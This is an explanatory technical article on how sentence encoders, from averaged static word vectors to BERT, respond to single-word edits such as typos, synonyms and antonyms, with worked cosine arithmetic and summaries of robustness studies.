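# How sentence encoders respond to single-word edits: mean pooling, summed embeddings and character-level encoders

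## How a sentence becomes a vector, and two ways to mishandle a one-word change

A sentence encoder is a model that maps a text of any length to one vector, a list of numbers of fixed size. Its designers want texts with similar meanings to get nearby vectors, so that a program can compare two texts by comparing their vectors. Search engines, clustering tools and duplicate detectors use such vectors, largely because comparing them is fast. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, can judge the similarity of two sentences directly, but it has to process them together, so every pair needs its own run. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) estimates that BERT takes about 65 hours to find the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences this way. Encoding each sentence once and comparing the vectors takes about five seconds.

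Encoding a sentence as a vector compresses it, which can lose information. Later programs receive only the vector, so they can detect a one-word change only if it alters the vector.

The example from here on is the sentence "the staff at the new hotel were very helpful today". It has ten words, and each of three edits replaces the ninth, "helpful". Changing it to "kind" nearly keeps the meaning, while changing it to "rude" reverses it. The third edit, "hlepful", swaps two letters, but most readers will easily recognize the intended word.

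### Five stages between the edit and the result

First the encoder splits the text into tokens, the units it can look up. A token may be a whole word, a piece of a word, a character or a byte. A word-level model has a fixed vocabulary and replaces every word outside it with the same unknown-word token, so "hlepful" and "hotle" become identical. BERT splits rarer words into pieces, so "robustness" becomes "robust" and "ness". A misspelt word may share no pieces with the correct word. In *Adv-BERT* (Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2020), changing "inspire" to "inspird" made BERT's tokenizer return "ins", "pi" and "rd". Swapping one common word for another, such as "kind" for "rude", changes only one token.

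Each token then needs a vector. The simplest design uses a static word embedding, which is looked up in a table and is the same in every sentence. GloVe, a widely used table from Stanford University, has a single vector for "club" whether the sentence is about golf or sandwiches. Other models build a word's vector from its character n-grams, the runs of n consecutive characters inside it.

The third stage, which some encoders omit, mixes the vectors by context. BERT and other transformer networks do this with a mechanism called attention, which recomputes each token's vector as a weighted combination of information from all the tokens in the sentence. This is repeated in every layer (BERT has 12 or 24), and the resulting vectors are called contextual embeddings. Replacing "helpful" can therefore alter all ten vectors, including those of "staff" and "hotel", whereas with static embeddings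 it alters only one.

Pooling comes fourth and turns many token vectors into one. Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the token vectors, each with $d$ coordinates, and let $s$ be the sentence vector. Mean pooling and sum pooling are

$$s_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i, \qquad s_{\text{sum}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i .$$

A weighted mean gives token $i$ a weight $w_i$, so that $s = \sum_i w_i x_i / \sum_i w_i$. Maximum pooling, which *Comparative Analysis of Pooling Mechanisms in LLMs* (2024) sets beside the mean as a way to keep the most salient features, takes the largest value in each coordinate $j$ separately:

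$$s_j = \max_{1 \le i \le n} x_{ij} .$$

Single-position readout uses the vector at one position $k$ as the sentence vector, so $s = x_k$. Position $k$ usually holds a special token that the model adds at the start of the text or, as in one of the two methods that *Distance-to-Distance Ratio* (2026) compares, at the end. This makes sense only after mixing by context, because without it the added token would have the same vector in every sentence.

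These rules can respond differently to the same edit. For example, if three tokens have the vectors (1, 4), (3, 0) and (2, 2), their mean is (2, 2), their sum is (6, 6) and their coordinate-wise maximum is (3, 4). Replacing the third vector with (2, −1) changes the mean to (2, 1) and the sum to (6, 3). The maximum stays at (3, 4) because neither the old nor the new third vector has the largest value in either coordinate.

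Finally, a program has to use the vector. The usual tool is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert} .$$

Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1 and ignores the lengths of the vectors. In the toy case, the cosine between the old and new means is about 0.95, and the cosine between the old and new sums is the same because each sum is the mean multiplied by three. The alternative is a classifier, a trained function that assigns a label to the vector, such as "positive review". A classifier has boundaries, so where the vector ends up matters as well as how far it moves.

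The later stages matter as much as the network, because contextual embeddings do not make good sentence vectors by themselves. Reimers and Gurevych compared several encoders on seven datasets of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. They measured the rank correlation between the encoders' cosine similarities and the ratings, with 100 as perfect agreement. Averaged GloVe vectors, which do not take context into account, scored 61.3. The mean of BERT's contextual embeddings scored 54.8, and the vector at BERT's special first token scored 29.2. After Reimers and Gurevych trained the same network on sentence pairs, with mean pooling, it scored 74.9.

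Cosine values from different encoders may also not be comparable, because one model may spread its sentence vectors widely while another crowds them into a narrow cone where every pair scores above 0.9. *CDAE* (2026), a study of noisy input, therefore adds a ranking test that compares each damaged sentence with all the clean ones and counts how often the original ranks first.

### What a good encoder should do with the three edits

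Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026), in *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, put the requirement in relative terms. An edit that keeps the meaning should leave the vector close to the original, and an edit that changes the meaning should move it further. For the hotel sentence this gives an order:

$$\cos(\text{original}, \text{hlepful}) \;\ge\; \cos(\text{original}, \text{kind}) \;>\; \cos(\text{original}, \text{rude}) .$$

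The misspelling should barely change the vector. "Kind" may shift it slightly, because kind staff are not quite the same as helpful staff. "Rude" should cause the largest shift of the three, but how large depends on the use. A search for remarks about hotel staff should return the "rude" sentence along with the original, so their vectors should be close, while sorting reviews into good and bad requires the two to be well apart.

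Some encoders move a sentence's vector further for a harmless edit than for one that changes its meaning. Keuren and colleagues inserted a single word into each sentence, either "not" or an article ("a", "the"), which they took to be harmless. They used a set of short Dutch descriptions of job skills. With GroNLP, a BERT model for Dutch, the two groups separated almost completely, and the negated sentences were further from the originals. With fastText, an older encoder built on static embeddings, the negated sentences stayed closer to the originals than the sentences with an added article. The comparison is a little unfair to fastText because an article in a random place often produces bad grammar, but a missing or extra "the" does not reverse a sentence's meaning, whereas "not" often does.

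### Oversensitivity and undersensitivity

An encoder is oversensitive to an edit if its output changes a lot even though the meaning stays the same, as when "helpful" is misspelled "hlepful". It is undersensitive if its output changes little or not at all even though the meaning changes, as when "helpful" is replaced with "rude".

The contrast goes back at least to *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, where Jia and Liang (2017) called the second failure "overstability". They noted that image classifiers change their answer after noise that people cannot see. Reading systems tend to make the opposite error and treat "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" as equivalent to a sentence about Tadakatsu in 1881. When Jia and Liang added to each paragraph a sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it, the average score of sixteen systems fell from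 75% to 36%.

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, give a formal version. Let $f(x)$ be the label that a model assigns to a text $x$, let $\mathcal{O}(x)$ be the true label, and let $x'$ be the text after a permitted edit. If the model was right about $x$, then

- $f(x') \neq f(x)$ while $\mathcal{O}(x') = \mathcal{O}(x)$ is a "fickle" error (oversensitivity);
- $f(x') = f(x)$ while $\mathcal{O}(x') \neq \mathcal{O}(x)$ is an "obstinate" error (undersensitivity).

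Other papers call these two failures sensitivity-based and invariance-based examples. Those definitions assume labels, but an encoder outputs only a vector. The nearest equivalent for an encoder is to place a meaning-preserving edit further from the original than a meaning-changing one, so a single comparison can show both failures. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example from SONAR, a multilingual sentence encoder from Meta. Two long sentences about research grants are identical except that one says "may be available" and the other "may very well be available", and their cosine similarity is 0.96. Negating one of them raises the similarity to 0.98. This pair was picked as an illustration, but the failure is common enough that none of the models tested in *ALEE* (2026) gets a perfect score. That test is built from minimal pairs, which are sentences that differ in one controlled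 respect.

It can therefore be misleading to call an encoder "robust". An encoder that gave every sentence the same vector would be immune to every typo, but useless. Training a model to ignore harmless edits can also make it ignore edits that change the meaning. Chen and colleagues trained BERT to decide whether one sentence follows from another, randomly replacing words with synonyms during training so that the model would learn to ignore such swaps. The share of cases in which an attacker could flip the answer with synonyms fell from 36% to 11%, but the share in which the model kept its old answer after an attacker had put in an antonym rose from 56% to 63%. With RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, it rose from 56% to 67%. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, had already found the same tradeoff in image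 classifiers, including some with a mathematical guarantee of stability.

This trade-off is not inevitable for text. A gentler training method in the same experiments cut the synonym-attack figure for BERT to 22% and left the antonym figure about the same. Still, a single robustness score doesn't show whether an encoder has learned to recognize "hlepful" as "helpful" or has stopped distinguishing "helpful" from "rude". Interpreting the score requires first deciding how the encoder should respond to each edit.

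Fixing how an encoder responds to a one-word edit is hard because few edits leave the meaning wholly intact. Chen and colleagues point out that dictionaries list "race" and "competition" as synonyms, but "competition" cannot replace "race" in "the whole race of human kind". Swapping a word for its antonym may also leave the correct answer unchanged, if the word has no bearing on the question the model must decide.

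### Random noise and chosen edits

Experiments differ in how they select edits. Some add random noise to the text at a fixed rate, regardless of the model. Others search for the edit that most degrades a particular model's performance.

Sun and colleagues measured the gap on a BERT classifier for film reviews, which labelled 92.9% of the clean sentences correctly. Accuracy fell to 86.1% with one typo in a randomly picked word, 91.7% with the typo in the least influential word, and 69.0% with it in the most influential word. They judged a word's influence on the output by the gradient, the rate at which the error changes with that word's vector. One typo therefore lowered the same model's accuracy on the same data by about seven or twenty-four points, depending on whether the word was picked at random or for its influence. In the hotel sentence, the difference is roughly that between a typo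 in "today" and one in "helpful".

*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) tested how well the cosine similarities of nine sentence encoders still agreed with human ratings after random noise was added to the text. The agreement score decays roughly as $e^{-k\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the share of words deleted or of characters replaced. Across the nine models, $k$ ranged from 1.41 to 1.57 for deleted words and from 5.68 to 8.70 for replaced characters. At a rate of one in ten, about 86% of the original score remains after word deletion, and between 42% and 57% after character replacement, depending on the model. Part of the gap between the two kinds of noise arises because replacing one character in ten damages about four in ten five-letter words. Tao and colleagues trace the spread between models under character noise mainly to tokenization. A character-level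 encoder, which has no word pieces to break up, held up well against character noise in their tests.

Edits chosen to fool a classifier can reverse that ranking. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) let an attacker try each permitted one-character edit of a film review until the classifier's label changed.

| Input to the classifier | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, one chosen edit |
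|---|---|---|
| Whole words | 79.2% | 58.6% |
| Words and characters | 80.5% | 56.6% |
| Characters only | 70.3% | 32.6% |
| Word pieces (BERT) | 90.3% | 45.8% |

The crude word-level model was the most robust to misspellings. It maps most misspellings of "helpful" to the same unknown-word token, so an attacker who tries fifty of them gets much the same result each time. A character-level model receives a different input for each misspelling, and one of them may well do harm.

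Pruthi and colleagues studied classifiers, while Tao and colleagues studied similarity scores from much newer models, so the two studies differ in more than the choice of edit. Sun and colleagues offer a closer comparison. They took typos chosen to hurt BERT and tested them on two other film-review classifiers. The one that used character information as well as GloVe vectors kept 79.8% accuracy, and the one that used GloVe alone kept 79.0%. Under Pruthi and colleagues' direct attack, the word-only classifier was instead ahead by two points, though both margins are small.

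Which figure matters depends on the application, because misspellings in search queries are mostly typos made in a hurry, while spammers misspell words on purpose.

The same encoder can change a sentence's vector too little after some one-word edits and too much after others. Two common explanations do not fully account for this difference. The first is dilution, meaning that each word has little influence on the average of ten word vectors. Dilution alone would shrink the effects of "kind", "rude" and "hlepful" alike. The second is that word pieces or characters let a model limit the effect of a misspelling, which is hard to reconcile with the attacks on BERT and on character-level classifiers.

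## Calculating how far one word moves an averaged or summed vector

Arithmetic is enough to check the dilution explanation when the word vectors are static, because an edit then changes only one of them.

These encoders predate BERT, but developers still build them when speed matters more than the last few points of accuracy. Wada, Hirakawa and colleagues (2025), in *Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation*, started from the transformer encoder GTE-base. For each word in a vocabulary of 150,000, they collected 100 sentences, ran GTE-base over them and averaged the word's contextual embeddings into one static vector. After some further training, the finished encoder simply looks up the vector for each word in a sentence and averages them. On one standard set of sentence pairs, its similarity scores had a rank correlation of 83.1 with human ratings, compared with 87.2 for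 GTE-base. It took 0.4 seconds on an ordinary processor, while GTE-base took 52.7. *SwiftEmbed* (2025) uses static lookup for real-time services, and *StaRSE* (2026) is a compact static encoder for Russian.

### What an edit does to the mean and to the sum

Let $e$ be the vector of "helpful", $e'$ the vector of its replacement and $n$ the number of words. Write $m$ for the mean of the word vectors and $t$ for their sum, with a prime for the value after the edit. The unchanged words cancel in the subtraction, which leaves

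$$m' - m = \frac{e' - e}{n}, \qquad t' - t = e' - e .$$

In the hotel sentence the mean moves a tenth as far as the sum. This is the sense in which averaging dilutes an edit, and it seems to recommend summing instead. But cosine similarity cancels the factor of $n$, as it cancelled the factor of three in the earlier toy case:

$$\cos(t, t') = \frac{n m \cdot n m'}{\lVert n m \rVert \, \lVert n m' \rVert} = \cos(m, m') .$$

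A program that compares sentences by cosine similarity therefore gets the same score whether the word vectors are summed or averaged. In many encoders the final sentence vectors are also identical, because the last step divides each vector by its own length. Wada and colleagues do this, as do the other static encoders in their comparison.

The choice does matter to a program whose result depends on vector length, such as a search tool that measures straight-line distance or a classifier that takes the raw vector as input. Even there, the sum's tenfold larger movement makes less difference than it suggests, because the sum is also ten times as long. Suppose that all word vectors have length 1, that "helpful" has a cosine of 0.7 with its replacement, and that all the other cosines between words are 0.3. The sum then moves by 0.77 and has length 6.1, while the mean moves by 0.077 and has length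 0.61. In both cases the movement is about 13% of the vector's length, and the vector turns by about seven degrees.

### The effect on cosine similarity

An exact formula follows if every word vector has length 1, any two different words in the sentence have the same cosine $c$, and the new word also has cosine $c$ with each of the words that stay. The remaining quantity is $s$, the cosine between the old word and the new one (a single number, unlike the sentence vector $s$ in the pooling formulas).

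The squared length of the sum consists of $n$ products of a word with itself, each equal to 1, and $n(n-1)$ products of two different words, each equal to $c$. This gives

$$\lVert t \rVert^2 = n + n(n-1)c = n\bigl(1 + (n-1)c\bigr),$$

and the new sum has the same length. The product $t \cdot t'$ has the same terms with one exception. At the edited position the old word meets the new one, so a 1 becomes an $s$, and the total falls by $1 - s$. Dividing by the squared length gives

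$$\cos = 1 - \frac{1 - s}{n\bigl(1 + (n-1)c\bigr)} .$$

The values below are illustrative, because the cosines that go into them are round numbers and not measurements.

| Words in the sentence | $c = 0$, $s = 0$ | $c = 0.3$, $s = 0.3$ | $c = 0.3$, $s = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.800 | 0.936 | 0.973 |
| 10 | 0.900 | 0.981 | 0.992 |
| 20 | 0.950 | 0.995 | 0.998 |

With $c = s = 0$ the word vectors are orthogonal, and replacing one word in ten lowers the cosine by exactly one tenth, as the word "dilution" suggests. When the word vectors share a common direction ($c > 0$), the drop is much smaller and shrinks faster as the sentence gets longer. Going from ten words to twenty halves the drop in the first column and divides it by about 3.6 in the other two. For large $n$ and positive $c$ the drop is close to $(1-s)/(cn^2)$, so doubling the length divides it by almost four.

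The length of a sum of $n$ word vectors grows only as $\sqrt{n}$ when the vectors are at right angles to each other, but in proportion to $n$ when they share a direction. The edit moves the sum by the same amount in both cases, so when the vectors share a direction, the angle it turns the sum through shrinks roughly as $1/n$. For small angles, one minus the cosine is about half the square of the angle, so it shrinks roughly as $1/n^2$. This pattern sets in once $(n-1)c$ is well above 1. With $c = 0.3$ it begins to show in sentences of five or six words, while with $c = 0.01$ it would take a text of several hundred words.

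A cosine of 0.992 looks like almost no change, but what it means depends on how similar unrelated sentences are. Under the same assumptions, two sentences of $n$ words with no word in common have the cosine

$$\frac{nc}{1 + (n-1)c},$$

which is 0.81 for ten words and $c = 0.3$. Everything from "unrelated" to "identical" has to fit between 0.81 and 1. Replacing one word with an unrelated one ($s = c$) uses up a tenth of that range, and the share is $1/n$ whatever the value of $c$. In general the share is

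$$\frac{1}{n} \cdot \frac{1-s}{1-c},$$

or 4.3% for the edit that gives 0.992. So the $1/n^2$ shrinkage misleads a program with a fixed threshold, such as one that treats every pair above 0.95 as duplicates. It matters far less to a program that ranks sentences by similarity, because the shared direction squeezes all the scores together.

By similar arithmetic, adding an eleventh word to the hotel sentence, with $c = 0.3$, gives a cosine of 0.991. The word's position does not matter, since a mean ignores order. The calculation does not use the word's meaning either, so "not" and "the" would have the same effect unless one of their vectors is longer or lies closer to the rest of the sentence. This helps explain why Keuren and colleagues could not separate negations from added articles with fastText.

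The least realistic assumption is that the new word fits the sentence as well as the old one did. A word that fits less well moves the average further. If its vector is at right angles to all the others, the cosine for a ten-word sentence falls to 0.974, a larger drop than in any of the ten-word cases with $c = 0.3$ in the table.

### Why "rude" moves the vector so little

When several edits change the same word, only $s$ differs between them in the formula. The "rude" sentence is further from the original than the "kind" sentence only if, in the word table, "rude" is further from "helpful" than "kind" is.

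Word tables often get this order wrong. Word2vec (Google, 2013) and GloVe both derive a word's vector from the words that occur near it. Both "helpful" and "rude" can follow "The staff were very", so the two words share many neighbours. *Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym-Synonym Distinction* (Nguyen, Schulte im Walde and Vu, 2016) illustrates this with "formal" and "informal". The noun "issue" occurs with both. "Conception" occurs only with "formal" and its synonyms, and "rumor" only with "informal" and its synonyms, but neighbours that distinguish the two words in this way are a minority.

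Nguyen and colleagues compared 1,050 synonym pairs with 1,050 antonym pairs, using skip-gram word2vec vectors. A randomly drawn synonym pair had a higher cosine than a randomly drawn antonym pair about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was nearly the same for adjectives, nouns and verbs. By the formula above, if a synonym replaces a word in one sentence and an antonym replaces a word in another of equal length, the averaged vectors rank the synonym edit as the larger change about one time in three.

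*An analysis of word embedding spaces and regularities*, a 2019 master's thesis by Gijón Agudo, reports similar results. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is 0 when two sets of values have the same distribution and 1 when they do not overlap. The statistic was 0.65 in word2vec and 0.54 in GloVe when comparing the cosine distances of synonyms with those of random word pairs. It never exceeded 0.12 when comparing synonyms with antonyms, under any of six distance measures. So $s$ indicates fairly well whether two words are related, but it poorly indicates what kind of relation they have.

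Newer models have not removed the problem. Luisto (2026), in *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections*, used five sets of vectors, two of them from commercial OpenAI models, and plotted the cosines of synonym and antonym pairs for four of the five. The two distributions looked much alike. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) examined Pythia, a family of language models, and found modest differences between synonyms and antonyms in the table of input vectors, but these differences vanished from the cosines in later layers. Words in the same category, such as "cat" and "dog", can also be near neighbours despite their different meanings, according to *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026), which builds a large graph of Turkish synonyms. Changing "hotel" to "hostel" would probably give a high $s$ for this reason.

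Word vectors contain some of the information needed to tell synonyms from antonyms, even though cosine similarity does not show it. Samenko, Tikhonov and Yamshchikov (2020), in *Intuitive Contrasting Map for Antonym Embeddings*, found that the cosines of synonyms and antonyms overlapped heavily in four word tables. A classifier they trained on the raw vectors of both words told synonyms from antonyms with 65% to 73% accuracy, depending on the table. A program that uses the direction of the movement may therefore separate "kind" from "rude" even when their cosines with "helpful" are equal.

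### Why some words have more pull than others

Real word vectors differ in length, and many encoders also multiply them by weights. The two have the same effect on a sum. If the edited word has weight $w$ and its replacement has the same weight, the earlier derivation gives

$$\cos = 1 - \frac{w^2 (1 - s)}{\lVert \sum_i w_i e_i \rVert^2} .$$

The drop in cosine depends on the square of the edited word's weight. In the hotel sentence with $c = 0.3$ and $s = 0.7$, raising the weight of "helpful" to 2 while the other nine words keep a weight of 1 lowers the cosine from 0.992 to 0.974. The drop below 1 is then more than three times as large.

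Two weighting schemes are common. TF-IDF, which search engines used long before neural networks, multiplies the frequency of a word in the document by its inverse document frequency, usually $\log(N/N_w)$, where $N$ is the number of documents in a collection and $N_w$ is the number that contain the word. A word that occurs in every document gets a weight of zero. Smooth inverse frequency (SIF) gives a word the weight

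$$\frac{a}{a + p(w)},$$

where $p(w)$ is its share of all the words in a large body of text and $a$ is usually 0.001. If "the" makes up 5% of the text and "helpful" 0.01%, their weights are about 0.02 and 0.91. With the squares in the formula, an edit to "helpful" counts about two thousand times as much as an edit to "the" with the same $s$. SIF also takes out the main direction that the sentence vectors share, which lowers $c$. Model2Vec, a current open-source package of static encoders, uses the SIF weights.

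Frequency weights suit the hotel sentence, because five of its ten words ("the" twice, "at", "were" and "very") carry little information about its topic. Once their weights are close to zero, the sentence behaves more like a five-word sentence, and a change to "helpful" shows up more clearly. Frequency weighting also reduces the weight of "not", which is a common word, so it can make an encoder less sensitive to negation.

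Refining word vectors through training can produce a similar pattern without a frequency rule. Wada and colleagues measured vector lengths for the 10,000 most frequent words in the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English texts labelled by part of speech. After refinement, proper nouns and other nouns had the longest vectors, while the relative lengths of articles, prepositions and numerals had dropped sharply. Rarer words also tended to have longer vectors, and the rank correlation between rarity and length rose from 0.39 before refinement to 0.49 after it. Wada and colleagues see this as a finer version of SIF because it accounts for a word's role as well as its frequency. The shorter vectors can be a problem for numerals, since changing "two nights" to "nine nights" may matter a great deal to a guest, yet the numeral contributes less to the average than "nights" does.

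### Proven limits on the movement

The cosine formula assumes equal cosines between words, which no real text has. Catellier, Vaiter and Garreau (2023) did without that assumption in *On the Robustness of Text Vectorizers*. They proved upper limits on the straight-line distance between a document's old and new vectors when any $r$ of its $n$ words change to any other words in the dictionary.

| Method | Upper limit on the movement | Effect of length |
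|---|---|---|
| Concatenation of word vectors | $\max \lVert e - e' \rVert \cdot \sqrt{r}$ | none |
| TF-IDF | $4kv \cdot r/n$ | falls as $1/n$ |
| TF-IDF, scaled to length 1 | $C\sqrt{r/n}$ | falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$ |
| doc2vec | $L \cdot r/n$, if $r/n$ is small enough | falls as $1/n$ |

Here $k$ is the count of the document's most repeated word, $v$ is the largest inverse document frequency in the dictionary, and $C$ and $L$ depend on the document and the model.

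Concatenation puts the word vectors end to end instead of pooling them. Changing one word moves the result by at most the distance between the old and new word vectors, as with a sum, regardless of document length. Cosine similarity does depend on length. For word vectors of length 1, the cosine between the two concatenations is $1 - (1-s)/n$, which is 0.97 for ten words and $s = 0.7$. The cosine for the average is 0.992, so the edit is easier to detect in the concatenation, where the words cannot reinforce each other.

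A document's TF-IDF vector is the mean of its word vectors if each word in the dictionary has its own axis and a vector along that axis whose length is the word's inverse document frequency. Swapping one word for another therefore moves the TF-IDF vector by exactly $\sqrt{v_{\text{old}}^2 + v_{\text{new}}^2}\,/n$, in line with the limit in the table. Different words are at right angles, so $c = s = 0$, and "kind" is as far from "helpful" as "rude" is. If all the words are different and have equal weights, the cosine between the document's vectors before and after one edit is $1 - 1/n$. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is twice the difference between 1 and the cosine, so the distance is $\sqrt{2/n}$. This matches the rate that Catellier and colleagues give for the scaled version.

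Doc2vec was much harder to analyze because no formula produces its vector directly. For each new document, the program searches for the vector that best helps a trained model predict the document's words, so changing a word changes the problem the program has to solve. Catellier and colleagues connected the old problem to the new one through a continuous series of intermediate problems and showed that the solution cannot diverge along the way. Each word contributes $1/n$ of the total that the search minimizes, so its influence shrinks as the document gets longer, as it would in a mean.

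They tested these rates on IMDB film reviews. They took the first few words of each review, then gradually longer stretches, and replaced five randomly chosen words in each stretch with random words from the dictionary. They repeated this several times and recorded the largest movement. It fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for scaled TF-IDF and roughly as $1/n$ for three versions of doc2vec trained on a thousand reviews.

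The TF-IDF experiment is better evidence for the rate than for the theorem, because its texts were too short for the proof to cover five replacements. The proof, in the appendix of Catellier and colleagues, requires that $r$ be small compared with the length of the document's vector of weighted word counts, which allows at most $\sqrt{n}/4$ changed words. Five replacements would therefore need a document of at least 400 words, and the stretches in the test were all under 200. Even a single replacement needs sixteen words, more than the hotel sentence has. The constant $C$ also contains the fourth root of the number of different words in the document. In short texts almost every word is different, so the proven limit falls only as $1/n^{1/4}$. The actual movement falls faster because the proof covers worse cases than random replacement produces.

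Catellier and colleagues call it "a satisfying fact" that small changes in long documents matter little to TF-IDF. That is useful when the change is a typo, but adding one "not" to a 300-word review is also a small change, and it can reverse a sentence's meaning. The limits depend on how many words change, regardless of what they mean, and no lower limit guarantees that an important change will register.

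### Speech-recognition errors and the plain average

If dilution protected an encoder, plain averages should cope well with text containing many wrong words. Voleti, Liss and Berisha (2018) tested this with simulated speech-recognition errors in *Investigating the Effects of Word Substitution Errors on Sentence Embeddings*. For each word, their simulator takes the 1,000 words with the highest GloVe cosine similarity, keeps those that sound close enough to the original, and picks one at random, favoring those closest in sound. For example, it replaced "Ukraine" with "Euro" and "looking" with "letting".

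Voleti and colleagues compared several ways of pooling word2vec vectors with InferSent, a neural encoder from 2017 that reads words in order and was trained on labelled sentence pairs. In the first test, they measured the similarity between each sentence and a damaged version of it. In the second, they damaged the sentences in a collection of rated pairs and measured how well the encoder's similarity scores still correlated with the human ratings. The table gives the results of the second test on the STS-benchmark collection, where 100 is perfect correlation.

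| Encoder | Similarity to the clean sentence, 50% of words wrong | Correlation, clean text | Correlation, 30% of words wrong | Share of correlation kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.776 | 67.4 | 45.6 | 68% |
| Mean without stop words | 0.742 | 68.6 | 50.0 | 73% |
| SIF | 0.592 | 70.4 | 52.1 | 74% |
| InferSent | between the mean and SIF | 74.8 | 55.6 | 74% |

Stop words are words such as "is" and "the". The plain mean moved the least and lost the most correlation. SIF moved the furthest, yet it kept nearly the same share of its correlation as InferSent.

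The cosine formula explains the result of the first test. Replacing $r$ words lowers similarity $r$ times as much as replacing one, so similarity should fall linearly as errors accumulate, and Voleti and colleagues found that it did for every method. SIF declines more steeply because it removes a shared direction, which lowers $c$ and spreads the scores out. Voleti and colleagues also cite SIF's weights as a reason, since a rare word gets more weight than the common word it replaces.

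The formula also shows why the small movement did not protect the correlation with human ratings. A shared direction pulls a damaged sentence towards its original, but it pulls unrelated sentences towards each other just as strongly. The correlation depends on how the scores vary from pair to pair, not on their absolute level or spread. If half the words in a sentence change to unrelated ones, the similarity falls halfway to the level of two unrelated sentences, whether that level is 0 or 0.81. The loss can therefore be large even when the cosine is 0.776. In the second test, both sentences in a pair also contain errors, and the errors in one are unrelated to those in the other.

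This explains why dilution did not help, but not why the plain mean came last. In the idealized case, removing the shared direction stretches all the scores equally and does not change the correlation. Real vectors are less regular, and Voleti and colleagues suspect that the removal step also removes some of the variation that the errors add. Giving less weight to common words probably contributes too. Dropping stop words altogether raised the share kept from 68% to 73% on STS-benchmark, but only from 68% to 69% on SICK, the other collection.

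InferSent scores higher than SIF but is only slightly more robust. It kept about 74% of its correlation on both collections, while SIF, which uses no neural network, kept 74% on STS-benchmark and 72% on SICK. InferSent also used fastText vectors where the averages used word2vec, so part of its lead over the plain mean may come from the word vectors.

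## When a small movement still changes a classifier's decision

A classifier's label changes when an edit moves the sentence vector across the boundary between two labels. A tiny movement is enough if the vector starts close to that boundary. Averaged word vectors often start close to it, because averaging dilutes the evidence for a label as much as the effect of an edit.

A linear classifier on the mean shows this most simply. It has a learned weight vector $w$ (unrelated to the word weights $w_i$ used earlier) and labels a text positive if $w \cdot m$ is above zero. Since $m$ is an average,

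$$w \cdot m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w \cdot e_i ,$$

so the text's score is the average of its word scores $w \cdot e_i$. Replacing one word changes the score by $w \cdot (e' - e)/n$.

Suppose nine words of the hotel sentence score 0 and "helpful" scores +1, so the text scores +0.1. Suppose also that the classifier wrongly scores "kind" at −0.2, perhaps because the word mostly occurred in phrases like "kind of dull" in its training reviews. Changing "helpful" to "kind" lowers the text's score by 0.12, to −0.02, and the label flips. The change is small, but it is larger than the margin, the distance between the original score and the boundary. With ninety more neutral words, the margin would be 0.01 and the change 0.012, so the label would still flip.

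Cosine similarity predicts such flips poorly because only movement along $w$ affects the score. Iyyer, Manjunatha and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Unordered Composition Rivals Syntactic Methods for Text Classification*, trained a linear classifier on the GloVe vectors of 3,000 positive and negative words. It labelled over 95% of 1,000 other words correctly, even though words of opposite meaning often have high cosine similarity. But in a sentence with a single opinion word, an error on that word decides the label.

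### When averaging and summing lead to different labels

If the classifier has no bias term (a constant added to the score), its score for the sum is $n$ times its score for the mean. The two scores have the same sign, so the classifier gives a text the same label whether it receives the sum or the mean. This is true of both the original text and any edited version.

A bias term $b$ breaks the equivalence when texts vary in length. The classifier on the mean outputs "positive" when the average word score is above $-b$, and the classifier on the sum does when that average is above $-b/n$. With $b = -0.05$, the hotel sentence scores +0.05 on the mean and +0.95 on the sum, so both classifiers output "positive". Adding twenty neutral words lowers the mean's score to about −0.02, which changes its decision, but leaves the sum's at +0.95, because only the mean divides the total evidence by the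 number of words.

Nonlinear layers can also make a classifier respond differently to the mean and the sum, though not always. ReLU, a common choice, replaces negative values with zero. Multiplying its input by ten multiplies its output by ten, so a network of ReLU layers without bias terms still gives the same labels for both. Tanh flattens out for large inputs, so one edit to a long text may hardly change the output when the embeddings are summed. In practice the two versions would also learn different weights, because the same $w$ gives larger scores, and hence more confident predictions, on the sum. Iyyer and colleagues report in a footnote that averaging did better than summing in their preliminary experiments.

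### Many edits at once

If an attacker changes $k$ words and each change shifts a word score by at most $\delta$, the mean score moves by at most

$$\frac{k\delta}{n}.$$

For a fixed $k$, this limit shrinks as the text grows. If every word may change, $k = n$ and the limit is $\delta$ at any length.

Suppose a 300-word review has thirty words that score +1 and the rest score 0. Its mean score is +0.1, like that of the hotel sentence, but changing a +1 to a −0.2 now moves the mean by only 0.004, so it takes 26 such edits to flip the label. Length makes the label harder to flip here because the number of opinion words grew with the text. But an attacker who may edit every word can flip the label without changing the thirty opinion words. Lowering the score of each of the 270 neutral words by 0.12 brings the total from 30 to −2.4, and each of these changes is a tenth the size of the one from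 "helpful" to "kind".

An attacker can easily find the worst combination of word substitutions against a linear classifier by picking the lowest-scoring permitted substitute for each word separately. This method fails when nonlinear layers follow the average, because the effect of one substitution then depends on the others.

### Whether deeper layers magnify small differences

Iyyer and colleagues built the deep averaging network, which averages the word vectors, passes the average through one or more layers and applies a linear classifier to the last layer's output. They argue that each layer magnifies small but meaningful differences between averages. Their example is a sentence that praises an actress, with "loved" replaced by "liked" or "despised". The three averages are almost identical, but those for "loved" and "liked" are slightly closer to each other than to the one for "despised",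 and further layers could widen that gap.

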